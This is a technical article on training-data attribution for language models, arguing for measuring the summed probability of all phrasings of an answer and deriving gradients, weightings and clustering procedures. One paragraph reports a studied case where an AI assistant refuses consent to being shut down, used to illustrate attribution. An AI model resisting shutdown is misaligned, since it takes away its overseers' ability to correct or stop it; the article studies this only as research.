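# Attributing the probability of a meaning, rather than one string, to a language model's training data

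## What training-data attribution measures, and why one string can be too narrow

Training-data attribution methods estimate how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. A researcher picks a model behaviour, and the method scores each document in the training set. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language*, define the score as proportional to the document's contribution to a given generation, which is a text the model has produced. Developers can use these scores to trace a wrong answer to its source or to select better data, and some researchers hope to base payments to rights holders on them.

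In practice, "a given generation" nearly always means one exact string, but many questions about models are broader. Someone who wants to know why a model credits Darwin with *On the Origin of Species* doesn't particularly care whether it writes "Charles Darwin" or "It was Darwin". An alternative is to sample many completions, have a judge group those that mean the same thing, and attribute a group's total probability to the training data. No published study seems to run the whole procedure on a language model, although most of its parts exist separately.

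### How a language model assigns a probability to a text

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to other words. Sampling means drawing one of these tokens at random, in proportion to its probability. The program adds the drawn token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The text that follows the prompt is called the completion, and a second run on the same prompt can give a different one.

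The probability of a whole completion $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model is asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species* and gives "Charles" a probability of 0.5, then "Darwin" 0.9, then the end marker 0.8. The completion "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.36, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Even if each token has probability 0.8, a given forty-token answer comes up only about once in 7,500 samples. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

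### From a counterfactual to a formula

Training-data attribution aims to measure how a model's behavior would change if its training data had been different. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the results, but this takes one training run per document, which is infeasible for a large model. Influence functions use calculus to estimate the effect without retraining. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

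Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on a training document $z$, which is low when the model gives that document a high probability. In the classical setting, training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over all $N$ documents. Now give one document a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves slightly, and at the new minimum the gradient of the average loss plus $\epsilon$ times the gradient of $L(z, \theta)$ must equal zero. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ shows how fast the parameters move:

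$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. What remains is to connect the movement of the parameters to the behaviour of interest. If a number $f(\theta)$ expresses that behaviour, the chain rule gives its influence function:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

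The rightmost term in the formula is the training-loss gradient, which measures how the loss on this document changes with each parameter. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. The inverse Hessian corrects for the rest of the training set by allowing large movements in directions that barely affect the loss on the other documents, and only small ones in directions that would raise it sharply. The measurement gradient, on the left, converts the movement into a change in $f$. With a single parameter, a training gradient of −0.4, a Hessian of 2 and a measurement gradient of 3, the influence is 0.6. Adding a second copy of the document to a set of 1,000 should then raise $f$ by about 0.0006, and removing the document should lower $f$ by the same amount.

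Neural networks break the assumptions behind this derivation because developers rarely train them to a minimum and the Hessian often has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues substitute a related matrix that always has one. The result then describes a model that stays close to its present parameters and outputs while the document gains weight, rather than one that is fully retrained. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the method. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier and compared predicted with actual losses. An existing method reached a rank correlation of 0.25, while their own, which differentiates through the entire training run, reached 0.96. On a two-billion-parameter language model, the existing methods did no better than guessing.

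What attribution tries to predict can also vary, because training twice on the same data can produce two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats attribution as a prediction about a distribution of training runs. All these difficulties come from the Hessian, the training gradients and the training process, so they remain whichever quantity one chooses to attribute.

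### The measurement function is a choice

That number is the output of the measurement function, which Ilyas and Engstrom define as any map from a model to a single number. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats what to attribute and how to attribute it as separate questions. They can be separated because $f$ enters the formula only through its gradient. Grosse and colleagues multiply that gradient by the inverse Hessian once for each query and compare the resulting vector with the gradient of every candidate document. To use a different measurement, a researcher has to replace only the gradient of $f$ and can keep the rest of the method unchanged.

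The main restriction on $f$ is that it must be differentiable, as *Concept Influence* (2026) states. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for training sentences that help a model prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Accuracy over pairs of sentences is the natural measure, but it has no usable gradient, because a small change in the parameters either leaves it unchanged or makes it jump. They instead used a smooth function of the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical construction being tested, and trained again. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 3 to 44 percentage points more than after removing matched random sentences, with a median of about 12. So attribution can identify documents that matter using a measurement other than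 the probability of one string.

Attribution studies still usually measure the probability of one string. Grosse and colleagues set $f(\theta) = \log p(y \mid x)$ for a fixed prompt and a fixed completion. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measure the loss on a single query text and observe that most earlier work does the same. Some studies narrow the string further. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measure the probability of one answer token, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures only the final answer, leaving out the intermediate steps that the model generates. Measuring one string is convenient because the negative log-probability of a text is the loss that the model was trained on, so the same code can compute the gradients for the query and for the training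 examples. The calculation also needs neither sampling nor a judge.

In the best-known query of Grosse and colleagues, the prompt tells an AI assistant that its experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The completion is a refusal of nearly sixty words, and attribution by default measures the log-probability of exactly those words in that order. For a model with 810 million parameters, the twenty most influential training passages mostly shared short runs of tokens with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared a theme. In one, the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert. Attributing a fixed string can evidently find passages related by meaning, but the score does not distinguish a passage that makes refusal more likely from one that makes this particular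 phrasing of a refusal more likely.

A measurement closer to the real question can predict worse. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that, for image-generating diffusion models, changes in an image's log-probability were predicted better by putting the ordinary training loss into the formula than by putting in the log-probability itself. The approximations elsewhere in the formula may interact with the choice of $f$, which is a reason to test a new measurement by retraining.

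### One answer, many strings

Researchers first met the problem with scoring single strings in multiple-choice tests, where the model's answer is usually taken to be the listed option with the highest probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may well put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is just as good an answer but isn't listed. As a result, "whirlpool bath" can score lower than "puddle". The paper calls this effect surface form competition, because different strings for the same concept compete for a fixed amount of probability. In another example, GPT-3 has to name the most populous nation in North America, and it ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

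Their remedy divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:", which compensates for strings that are rare in general. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The correction still scores one string per option and doesn't add up the probabilities of different phrasings.

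Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced each correct option in a science test with its highest-scoring paraphrase and left the wrong options unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for a model with one billion parameters and by about 14 for models with three and eight billion. Some rise was inevitable, because choosing the best of several wordings for only the correct options favours them, but its size is still evidence of sensitivity to wording. Accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points when only the wrong options were replaced in this way. Models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were sensitive too.

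The discussion so far is about how high a string's probability is, but attribution is about how that probability changes. The table gives invented probabilities for the Darwin question before and after each of two documents is given more weight in training.

| Completion | Now | More weight on document A | More weight on document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Charles Darwin" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| "Darwin" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
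| Other phrasings of the same answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| **All phrasings of "Darwin"** | **0.70** | **0.70** | **0.77** |
| "Alfred Russel Wallace" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The most probable single string is a wrong answer, although the model answers correctly 70% of the time. Document A might be a biography that uses the surname alone. It lowers the log-probability of "Charles Darwin" by 0.69 without changing how often the model answers correctly. Document B makes every phrasing of the right answer more likely and raises the log-probability of "Charles Darwin" by 0.10. Attribution based only on that string would therefore rank A as a much stronger influence than B, and as a harmful one. These numbers are made up, so they don't show how often real documents behave like A.

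### Adding up the phrasings

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) define the probability of an answer option as the summed probability of all strings that express the same thing. A model free of surface form competition would choose the option with the largest sum. Because the full set of strings is rarely known, they used a bound instead of computing the sum. If the listed options together hold 0.90 of the probability, unlisted synonyms can hold at most 0.10. When the top option has 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, adding the whole 0.10 to the runner-up would not change the winner.

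They used the bound to check how much competition matters. Showing the options in the prompt moved most of the probability onto them. With two worked examples added, competition could have changed an instruction-tuned model's prediction in at most 5% of cases. Higher total probability on the options did not reliably come with higher accuracy. Across three test sets, the two rose together for the strongest models (correlations of 0.86 to 1.00) but moved in opposite directions for two models trained only to predict the next token (−0.42 to −0.91). These correlations don't test a sum over the phrasings of one answer, because the total covers the wrong options as well as the right one, and a model can put all its probability on the listed options while giving a wrong one the most. Showing the options does make a sum over phrasings less worth computing, because a model picking from a printed list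 has much less freedom of phrasing than one answering in its own words.

We can call the set of completions to a prompt that mean the same thing a meaning class, and the sum of their probabilities the class probability, $P(C)$. This is the chance that a completion sampled from the model gives this answer in any wording. Janeiro and colleagues considered summing over paraphrases for their own purpose but preferred the single best-scoring one because, they argued, a model that knows a fact in any wording knows it. That makes sense for a test of knowledge. For attribution, the best-scoring paraphrase is still one string, with the same sensitivity to wording that a document like A benefits from. Users also see whichever phrasing the model samples, which may not be the best-scoring one.

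Using the class probability as a measurement function requires sampling, because there are too many possible phrasings to list. If 70 of 100 sampled completions name Darwin, the estimate is 0.70. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention in a footnote that sampling and clustering can approximate the sum over phrasings, but they call the approximation noisy. Other researchers use the same technique to measure a model's uncertainty.

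An equivalence judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, must also decide which samples belong in the same class. This decision is not always clear-cut. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that paraphrases are often similar rather than identical in meaning, and carry different amounts of information. "Darwin" and "the naturalist Charles Darwin, in 1859" agree on the author, but only the second gives a date. Whether they belong in one class depends on what the person asking wants to know.

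Finally, the formula requires a gradient. A judge's yes-or-no verdict doesn't provide a usable one, and neither did the accuracy score that Dai and colleagues had to give up. The class probability does, because the verdicts only determine which strings are in the sum. Each string's probability is a smooth function of the parameters, so the sum is also smooth if the class is held fixed.

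## The class probability and its gradient

A few lines of calculus give the gradient of the class probability that the influence formula needs. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the class probability to measure how uncertain a model is. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, it is

$$P(C) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, so the class of answers that mean Paris has probability 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues assume that sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation. In particular, if one text means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, then the first means the same as the third. Every completion therefore belongs to exactly one class, and the class probabilities add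 up to 1.

The sum covers every string the judge would accept, including strings that never appear in a sample. Holding the judge fixed means applying the same rule before and after any change to the training data, so the change affects the probabilities $p(y)$ but not the set of accepted strings.

The definition also suits models that reason at length before they answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on training models with right-or-wrong feedback, adds up the probabilities of all the reasoning texts that lead to the correct final answer. Such a class can contain very many transcripts with little in common except the answer, so the probability of any single transcript is a poor guide to how often the model reaches that answer.

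### The gradient as an average of score vectors

The score vector of a completion, $s(y) = \nabla \log p(y)$, is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. It is the training-loss gradient of that text with the sign reversed. Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla p(y) / p(y)$, the gradient of the probability itself is $p(y)\,s(y)$. Adding these up over the class gives

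$$\nabla P(C) = \sum_{y \in C} \nabla p(y) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y)\, s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \in C\}\, s(y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}$ is the average over completions $y$ sampled from the model, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \in C\}$ is 1 if $y$ is in the class $C$ and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, has used this identity for decades. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE after an algorithm Williams published in 1992, averages score vectors weighted by an outcome. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of the class of correct answers. Much of the recent mathematics of training language models with such rewards therefore also applies to attribution.

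Dividing by $P(C)$ gives the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla \log P(C) = \frac{\nabla P(C)}{P(C)} = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{p(y)}{P(C)}\, s(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y) \mid y \in C\big]$$

The fraction $p(y)/P(C)$ is $p(y \mid C)$, the probability of a phrasing given that the answer falls in the class. So the gradient of $\log P(C)$ is the average score vector of completions drawn from the class. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this formula in these steps for the set of correct answers to a question, and *RL2ML* (2026) uses it to estimate the gradient from the successful samples alone. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) had already given the formula in *From Language to Programs* for a system that turns instructions into short computer programs, where many programs produce the same result.

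The derivation also shows that the score vectors average to zero over everything the model might write, which is useful later. When $C$ is the set of all completions, their probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of the sum is zero and $\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = 0$.

### From gradients to influences

The influence formula is linear in the measurement gradient, so an average of such gradients produces the same average of influences:

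$$I_{\log P(C)}(z) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid C)\; I_{\log p(y)}(z)$$

A document's influence on the log-probability of a meaning is therefore the probability-weighted average of its influences on the individual phrasings. In the Paris example, the weights are 5/9 for "Paris" and 4/9 for "It's Paris". A document with influence 0.9 on the first and −0.9 on the second has an influence of only 0.1 on the class, because the two effects mostly cancel. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for robots, with the success or failure of each attempt as the weight.

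Linearity also saves computation, because a researcher can average the score vectors first and then multiply by the inverse Hessian once, instead of repeating that slow step for every phrasing. The equation still holds when an approximation replaces the true Hessian, as in the work of Grosse and colleagues, provided that the same matrix is used for every string. It fails for methods that rescale each string's gradient to a standard length before comparing it with the training gradients, because rescaling changes the weights in the average. The equation also doesn't guarantee accurate influence estimates. If the influence formula poorly predicts how a document affects each phrasing, averaging can cancel some of the errors, but not those that all the phrasings share.

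### Separating content from wording

For any completion in the class, the definition of conditional probability gives $p(y) = P(C)\,p(y \mid C)$. Taking logarithms,

$$\log p(y) = \log P(C) + \log p(y \mid C)$$

The first term concerns content, or how likely the model is to give this answer in any wording. The second, the wording term, concerns how likely the model is to use this phrasing when it gives the answer. Fixed-string attribution measures their sum.

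Each term has its own gradient, and the gradients of the wording terms cancel over the class:

$$\sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid C)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid C) = \sum_{y \in C} \nabla p(y \mid C) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A document's influence on a fixed string is the sum of its influence on the meaning and its influence on the wording. The influence on the wording averages to zero over the class, because the conditional probabilities of the phrasings always add up to 1 and one phrasing can gain share only if others lose it. This influence is exactly the difference between attributing the string and attributing the meaning.

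The split applies to large changes too. In the Darwin example, document A lowers the log-probability of "Charles Darwin" entirely through the wording term, and document B raises it entirely through the content term.

Fixed-string attribution and class attribution agree when the class contains only one string, or when a document raises or lowers the probabilities of all the phrasings in the same proportion. They are usually close when one phrasing has nearly all of the class's probability, because the wording gradients, weighted by each phrasing's share of that probability, sum to zero, and the other phrasings have little weight. This is the case for a model that must answer with a single letter, but not for one that gives a sixty-word refusal. If a model refuses a request half the time and gives one particular refusal a log-probability of −60, the content term is −0.7 and the wording term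 is −59.3. A large term can still have a small gradient, so experiments are needed to determine how much of a real string's gradient comes from wording.

### Two documents in the opposite order

The wording term can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a model has four possible completions. Three of them, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, are phrasings of the same answer with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fourth is a wrong answer with probability 0.4. Each completion has a logit, a number that the model exponentiates and divides by the sum of all four exponentials to get the completion's probability. Giving document A more weight in training raises the logits of all three phrasings at a rate of 1. Giving document B more weight raises the logit of $a_1$ at a rate of 1 and lowers the logits of $a_2$ and $a_3$ at the same rate. Neither document changes the logit of the wrong answer.

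The log-probability of a completion rises at a rate equal to its own push minus the probability-weighted average push on all four completions. For document A the average push is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the log-probability of each phrasing rises at a rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For document B the average is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, so the log-probability of $a_1$ rises at a rate of 1 and those of the other two phrasings fall at the same rate.

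| Rate of change of | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| $\log p(a_1)$ | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| $\log p(a_2)$ | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| $\log p(a_3)$ | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| $\log P(C)$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wording term of $a_1$ | 0 | 1.0 |

The three phrasings have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 within the class. For document B, the weighted average is 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 0. Attribution based on $a_1$ ranks B well above A, while attribution based on the meaning ranks A first and gives B no influence. If the researcher had sampled $a_2$ instead, B would have looked harmful.

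These are rates, so they are accurate only for small pushes. A push of 0.1 from document A takes $P(C)$ from 0.600 to 0.624 and $p(a_1)$ from 0.300 to 0.312. The same push from document B takes them to 0.601 and 0.331. A push of 1 from A would raise $P(C)$ to 0.80. The same push from B would raise it to about 0.70, because exponentiating makes the gain of $a_1$ larger than the losses of the others. An influence of zero means that the measurement does not change at first, but a large change to the training data can still move it.

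Real models assign logits to tokens, not to whole completions, and all phrasings depend on the same parameters. A document can therefore rarely raise the probability of one phrasing and lower that of similar phrasings as cleanly as B does.

### Choosing between P, log P and log-odds

The derivations so far produce two candidate measurements, $P(C)$ and its logarithm. A third is the log-odds, $\log [P(C)/(1-P(C))]$, which is 0 when the answer is as likely as not and has no upper or lower limit. It equals the log-probability of the class minus the log-probability of everything outside it. Both are sums over fixed sets of strings, so the formula for $\nabla \log P(C)$ applies to each of them:

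$$\nabla \log \frac{P(C)}{1 - P(C)} = \mathbb{E}[s(y) \mid y \in C] - \mathbb{E}[s(y) \mid y \notin C]$$

The gradient of the log-odds is the mean score vector inside the class minus the mean score vector outside it. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, call this difference the gradient gap and use it to study when training on right-or-wrong rewards succeeds.

The other two gradients are multiples of the gap. Write $g^+$ for the mean score inside the class, $g^-$ for the mean outside it and $P$ for $P(C)$. Because score vectors average to zero over all completions, $P g^+ + (1-P) g^- = 0$. Solving for $g^-$ and subtracting gives $g^+ - g^- = g^+/(1-P)$, and therefore

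$$\nabla \log P = (1-P)(g^+ - g^-), \qquad \nabla P = P(1-P)(g^+ - g^-)$$

For one prompt and one class, all three gradients point in the same direction, so they rank the training documents identically and differ only in the scale of the scores. In the example above, document A's rates are 0.24 for $P$, 0.4 for $\log P$ and 1.0 for the log-odds, while document B's are all zero. Davis and Recht make the equivalent point about training, where maximising any increasing function of $P$ is the same problem if there is only one question.

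The choice starts to matter when a researcher sums over several prompts, for instance to find the documents behind a model's general tendency to refuse, because each prompt's gap then has a different weight in the total.

| $P(C)$ for the prompt | Weight when summing $P$ | Weight when summing $\log P$ | Weight when summing log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
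| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

Summing probabilities gives the most weight to prompts where the answer's probability is near one half, while summing log-probabilities gives the most weight to prompts where it is low. Summing log-odds weights all prompts equally.

Training experiments suggest that these weights can matter a good deal. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. The weighting that corresponds to $\log P$ reached about 80%, while the weightings for $P$ and for log-odds reached about 74%. Part of the advantage over $P$ may arise because their version of the $\log P$ method also learns from puzzles on which every sampled answer was wrong. When they started from models that already solved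 30% or 40% of the problems, the $P$ and $\log P$ weightings did about equally well. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function of $P$ over $P$ itself. The weights in training decide how fast a model learns, whereas attribution leaves the model unchanged, so these results are not evidence about which measurement attributes best. They do show that the three sums can move a model in noticeably different directions.

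A second difference appears when influences are used to predict a large change. Suppose $P = 0.9$ and the influences of a set of documents predict that adding them will raise the log-odds by 2. The predicted probability is then 0.985. The equivalent prediction made directly on $P$ is 0.9 + 0.09 × 2 = 1.08, which is impossible, and the one made on $\log P$ also gives a probability above 1. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), an attribution method that approximates a neural network by a simpler model, measures the raw logit of a two-way classifier, which is the log-odds of one of its labels. In logistic regression, the simple model behind the method, the log-odds are a linear function of the parameters, so a first-order prediction of how they change with the parameters is exact. The log-odds of a meaning class in a language model may not be linear in the parameters, but any prediction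 made on them still gives a probability between 0 and 1.

For comparisons with fixed-string attribution, $\log P(C)$ is the natural choice because the split into content and wording is stated in logarithms. Log-odds seem better for predicting large changes or for giving every prompt equal weight. Plain $P(C)$ suits questions about absolute frequency, such as which documents are responsible for the most bad replies. For that question, a rise from 10% to 20% matters more than a rise from 0.001% to 0.01%, although the second is the larger change in $\log P(C)$.

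### Why the gradient of P shrinks near 0 and 1

The factor $P(1-P)$ suggests that the gradient of $P$ becomes small when the model almost never or almost always gives the answer. That conclusion needs one more step, because the gap could in principle grow as fast as the factor shrinks. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, supply a bound. Let $V$ be the expected reward for a prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own completions. They prove that

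$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the output length in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the token logits can respond to a change in the parameters. When the sampled completions all earn nearly the same reward, the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, makes the gradient close to zero, even if that reward is poor.

For a meaning class the reward is the indicator, so $V = P$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{P(1-P)}$. The factor $\sigma^{2/3}$ is 0.63 at $P = 0.5$ and 0.10 at $P = 0.001$. A 0-or-1 reward allows a tighter bound. Each token adds at most $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma$ to the length of a score vector, so every score vector has length at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma$, and two averages of score vectors differ by at most twice that. The gradient of $P$ therefore has length at most $2\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma\,P(1-P)$, which is about 250 times smaller at $P = 0.001$ than at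 $P = 0.5$.

The effect is common in practice. Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets and found that three contained many prompts with a reward deviation near zero and a reward well below the maximum. Reinforcement learning brought little improvement on those prompts. Supervised finetuning, which raises the log-probability of given target texts, avoids this problem because its gradient need not vanish until the loss is near its minimum. A follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves that when the reward varies little, the higher derivatives of the training objective shrink along with the gradient. The objective is then flat in a region around the current parameters, and training takes a long time to leave that region.

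An attribution study that sums $P$ over many prompts will therefore give little weight to documents that affect rare behaviour. A document that doubles the chance of a dangerous answer from 0.001 to 0.002 changes $P$ by 0.001, but changes both $\log P$ and the log-odds by about 0.69. When $P$ is close to 1, only the log-odds change substantially when the error rate doubles. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.999 to 0.998, $P$ and $\log P$ each fall by about 0.001, while the log-odds fall by 0.69. Neither logarithm makes a rare answer easier to sample, so the number of samples needed to estimate these gradients is a separate problem.

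### Weighting phrasings equally

A researcher could avoid sampling by writing out a list of paraphrases and averaging their log-probabilities. This also blends many wordings into one number, but it is a different measurement. By the split into content and wording, for a class of $n$ phrasings,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in C} \log p(y) = \log P(C) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in C} \log p(y \mid C)$$

The wording terms cancel only when each phrasing is weighted by its own probability, so equal weights leave a remainder. This remainder is largest when all the phrasings are equally likely, so a document that only evens out the phrasings would count as a positive influence, even though the model gives the answer no more often. In the four-completion example, document B has no effect on how often the model gives the answer, but its equal-weight influence is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33, which makes it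 look harmful.

Equal weighting also depends heavily on which paraphrases are on the list. Suppose the class includes a fourth phrasing with a probability of 0.001, and a document lowers that phrasing's log-probability at a rate of 3. The phrasing changes the class influence by about −0.005 with probability weighting, but contributes −0.75 with equal weighting. Removing duplicate samples can cause the same problem. If 50 of 100 samples read "Paris" and 40 read "It's Paris", a plain average over the 90 accepted samples gives the two phrasings the right weights of 5/9 and 4/9. Removing duplicates first changes both weights to 1/2.

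Guu and colleagues had a good reason to favour equal weights in training. Their system learned from instructions paired with the correct result, and on average at least 1,600 programs per example produced that result, nearly all of them by accident. If an accidental program is 100 times as likely as the right one, probability weighting puts about 99% of the gradient weight on the accidental program. Equal weighting raised accuracy on five-step instructions from 33.5% to 42.4% in one of their three domains, but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another and from 48.3% to 46.3% in the third. Maximising $P$ instead of $\log P$ left accuracy below 1% in all three, as expected, because a newly initialised model almost never finds a correct program.

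Their aim was to change which program the model prefers. Attribution is meant to explain why the model behaves as it does, so a phrasing that users see 100 times as often should count 100 times as much. Equal weights make sense if the question is whether the model has learned an answer in every form, including those it seldom uses.

### When the judge changes with the model

All of these results assume that the judge stays the same while the model's parameters move. The assumption fails if the model under study also decides which of its own answers are equivalent. Let $J_\theta(y)$ be the degree, between 0 and 1, to which such a judge places completion $y$ in the class. The measurement is now $\sum_y p_\theta(y) J_\theta(y)$, and the product rule gives two terms:

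$$\nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) J_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_\theta(y)\, s(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla J_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term is the average of score vectors. The second term describes how the verdicts change, and the standard estimator leaves it out. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) separates the same two terms for any reward that depends on the model's parameters.

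Some training methods create this situation on purpose. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to grade texts. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a score, and the reward depends on the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores. Those probabilities depend on the parameters being trained, so *REAL* uses the full gradient with both terms. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) also uses the full gradient. Its model produces a chain of reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability that the same model gives to the correct answer.

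In attribution, the second term would mix changes in the judge's verdicts with changes in the completions' probabilities. Suppose a completion gives "Darwin and Wallace" as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, with probability 0.2, and the model acting as judge counts this as naming Darwin. A new training document about the two naturalists then leads the model to treat it as a different answer. The measured probability of the Darwin class drops by 0.2, even though every completion is as likely as before. If the verdicts are only yes or no, the gradient doesn't predict this drop, because the derivative of the verdict is zero until the verdict flips.

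If the judge is a separate model or a frozen copy of the original, the second term is exactly zero, because the verdicts don't depend on the parameters that training changes. The same frozen judge then has to grade completions from both the original and the retrained model, including phrasings that only the retrained model produces.

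## Sorting sampled completions into meaning classes

A judge that compares two texts at a time doesn't yet produce meaning classes. A further procedure has to turn its verdicts into groups, and the usual one comes from research on uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the sum over equivalent completions to compute semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different meanings:

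$$SE = -\sum_{C} P(C) \log P(C)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every completion means the same thing. In the earlier example of the French capital, the entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 over meanings, so most of the model's apparent uncertainty is about phrasing.

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether high semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question from models in the open OPT family with up to 30 billion parameters. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On trivia questions, semantic entropy reached 0.83 and a length-adjusted entropy over strings reached 0.80. Just counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79, because the model's answers had an average of 3.9 meanings on questions it got wrong, compared with 1.9 on questions it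 got right.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and sentence-length answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.79 and entropy over strings scored 0.69. They also examined biographies written by GPT-4. Comparing whole biographies fails because two texts can agree on some facts and differ on others, so they split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers.

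Later work has surpassed both sets of results. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, ranked eleven uncertainty measures by how well they flag wrong answers, and semantic entropy placed between seventh and eleventh. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, kept the existing formulas but replaced the judge with a model trained to recognise when two responses give the same answer to the same question. Their best version averaged an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. That result matters for attribution, which uses the judge and the grouping but not the entropy. However, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate classes, because a rough grouping may be enough to flag errors.

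### The algorithm on five answers

The procedure of Kuhn and colleagues takes the sampled completions one at a time. The first starts a class and becomes its representative. The program compares each later completion with the representative of every existing class, and the two match if a judge finds that each implies the other (bidirectional entailment). The program attaches the question to both texts because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. A completion that matches a representative joins its class, and one that matches none starts a new class. The program then adds up the probabilities of the completions in each class.

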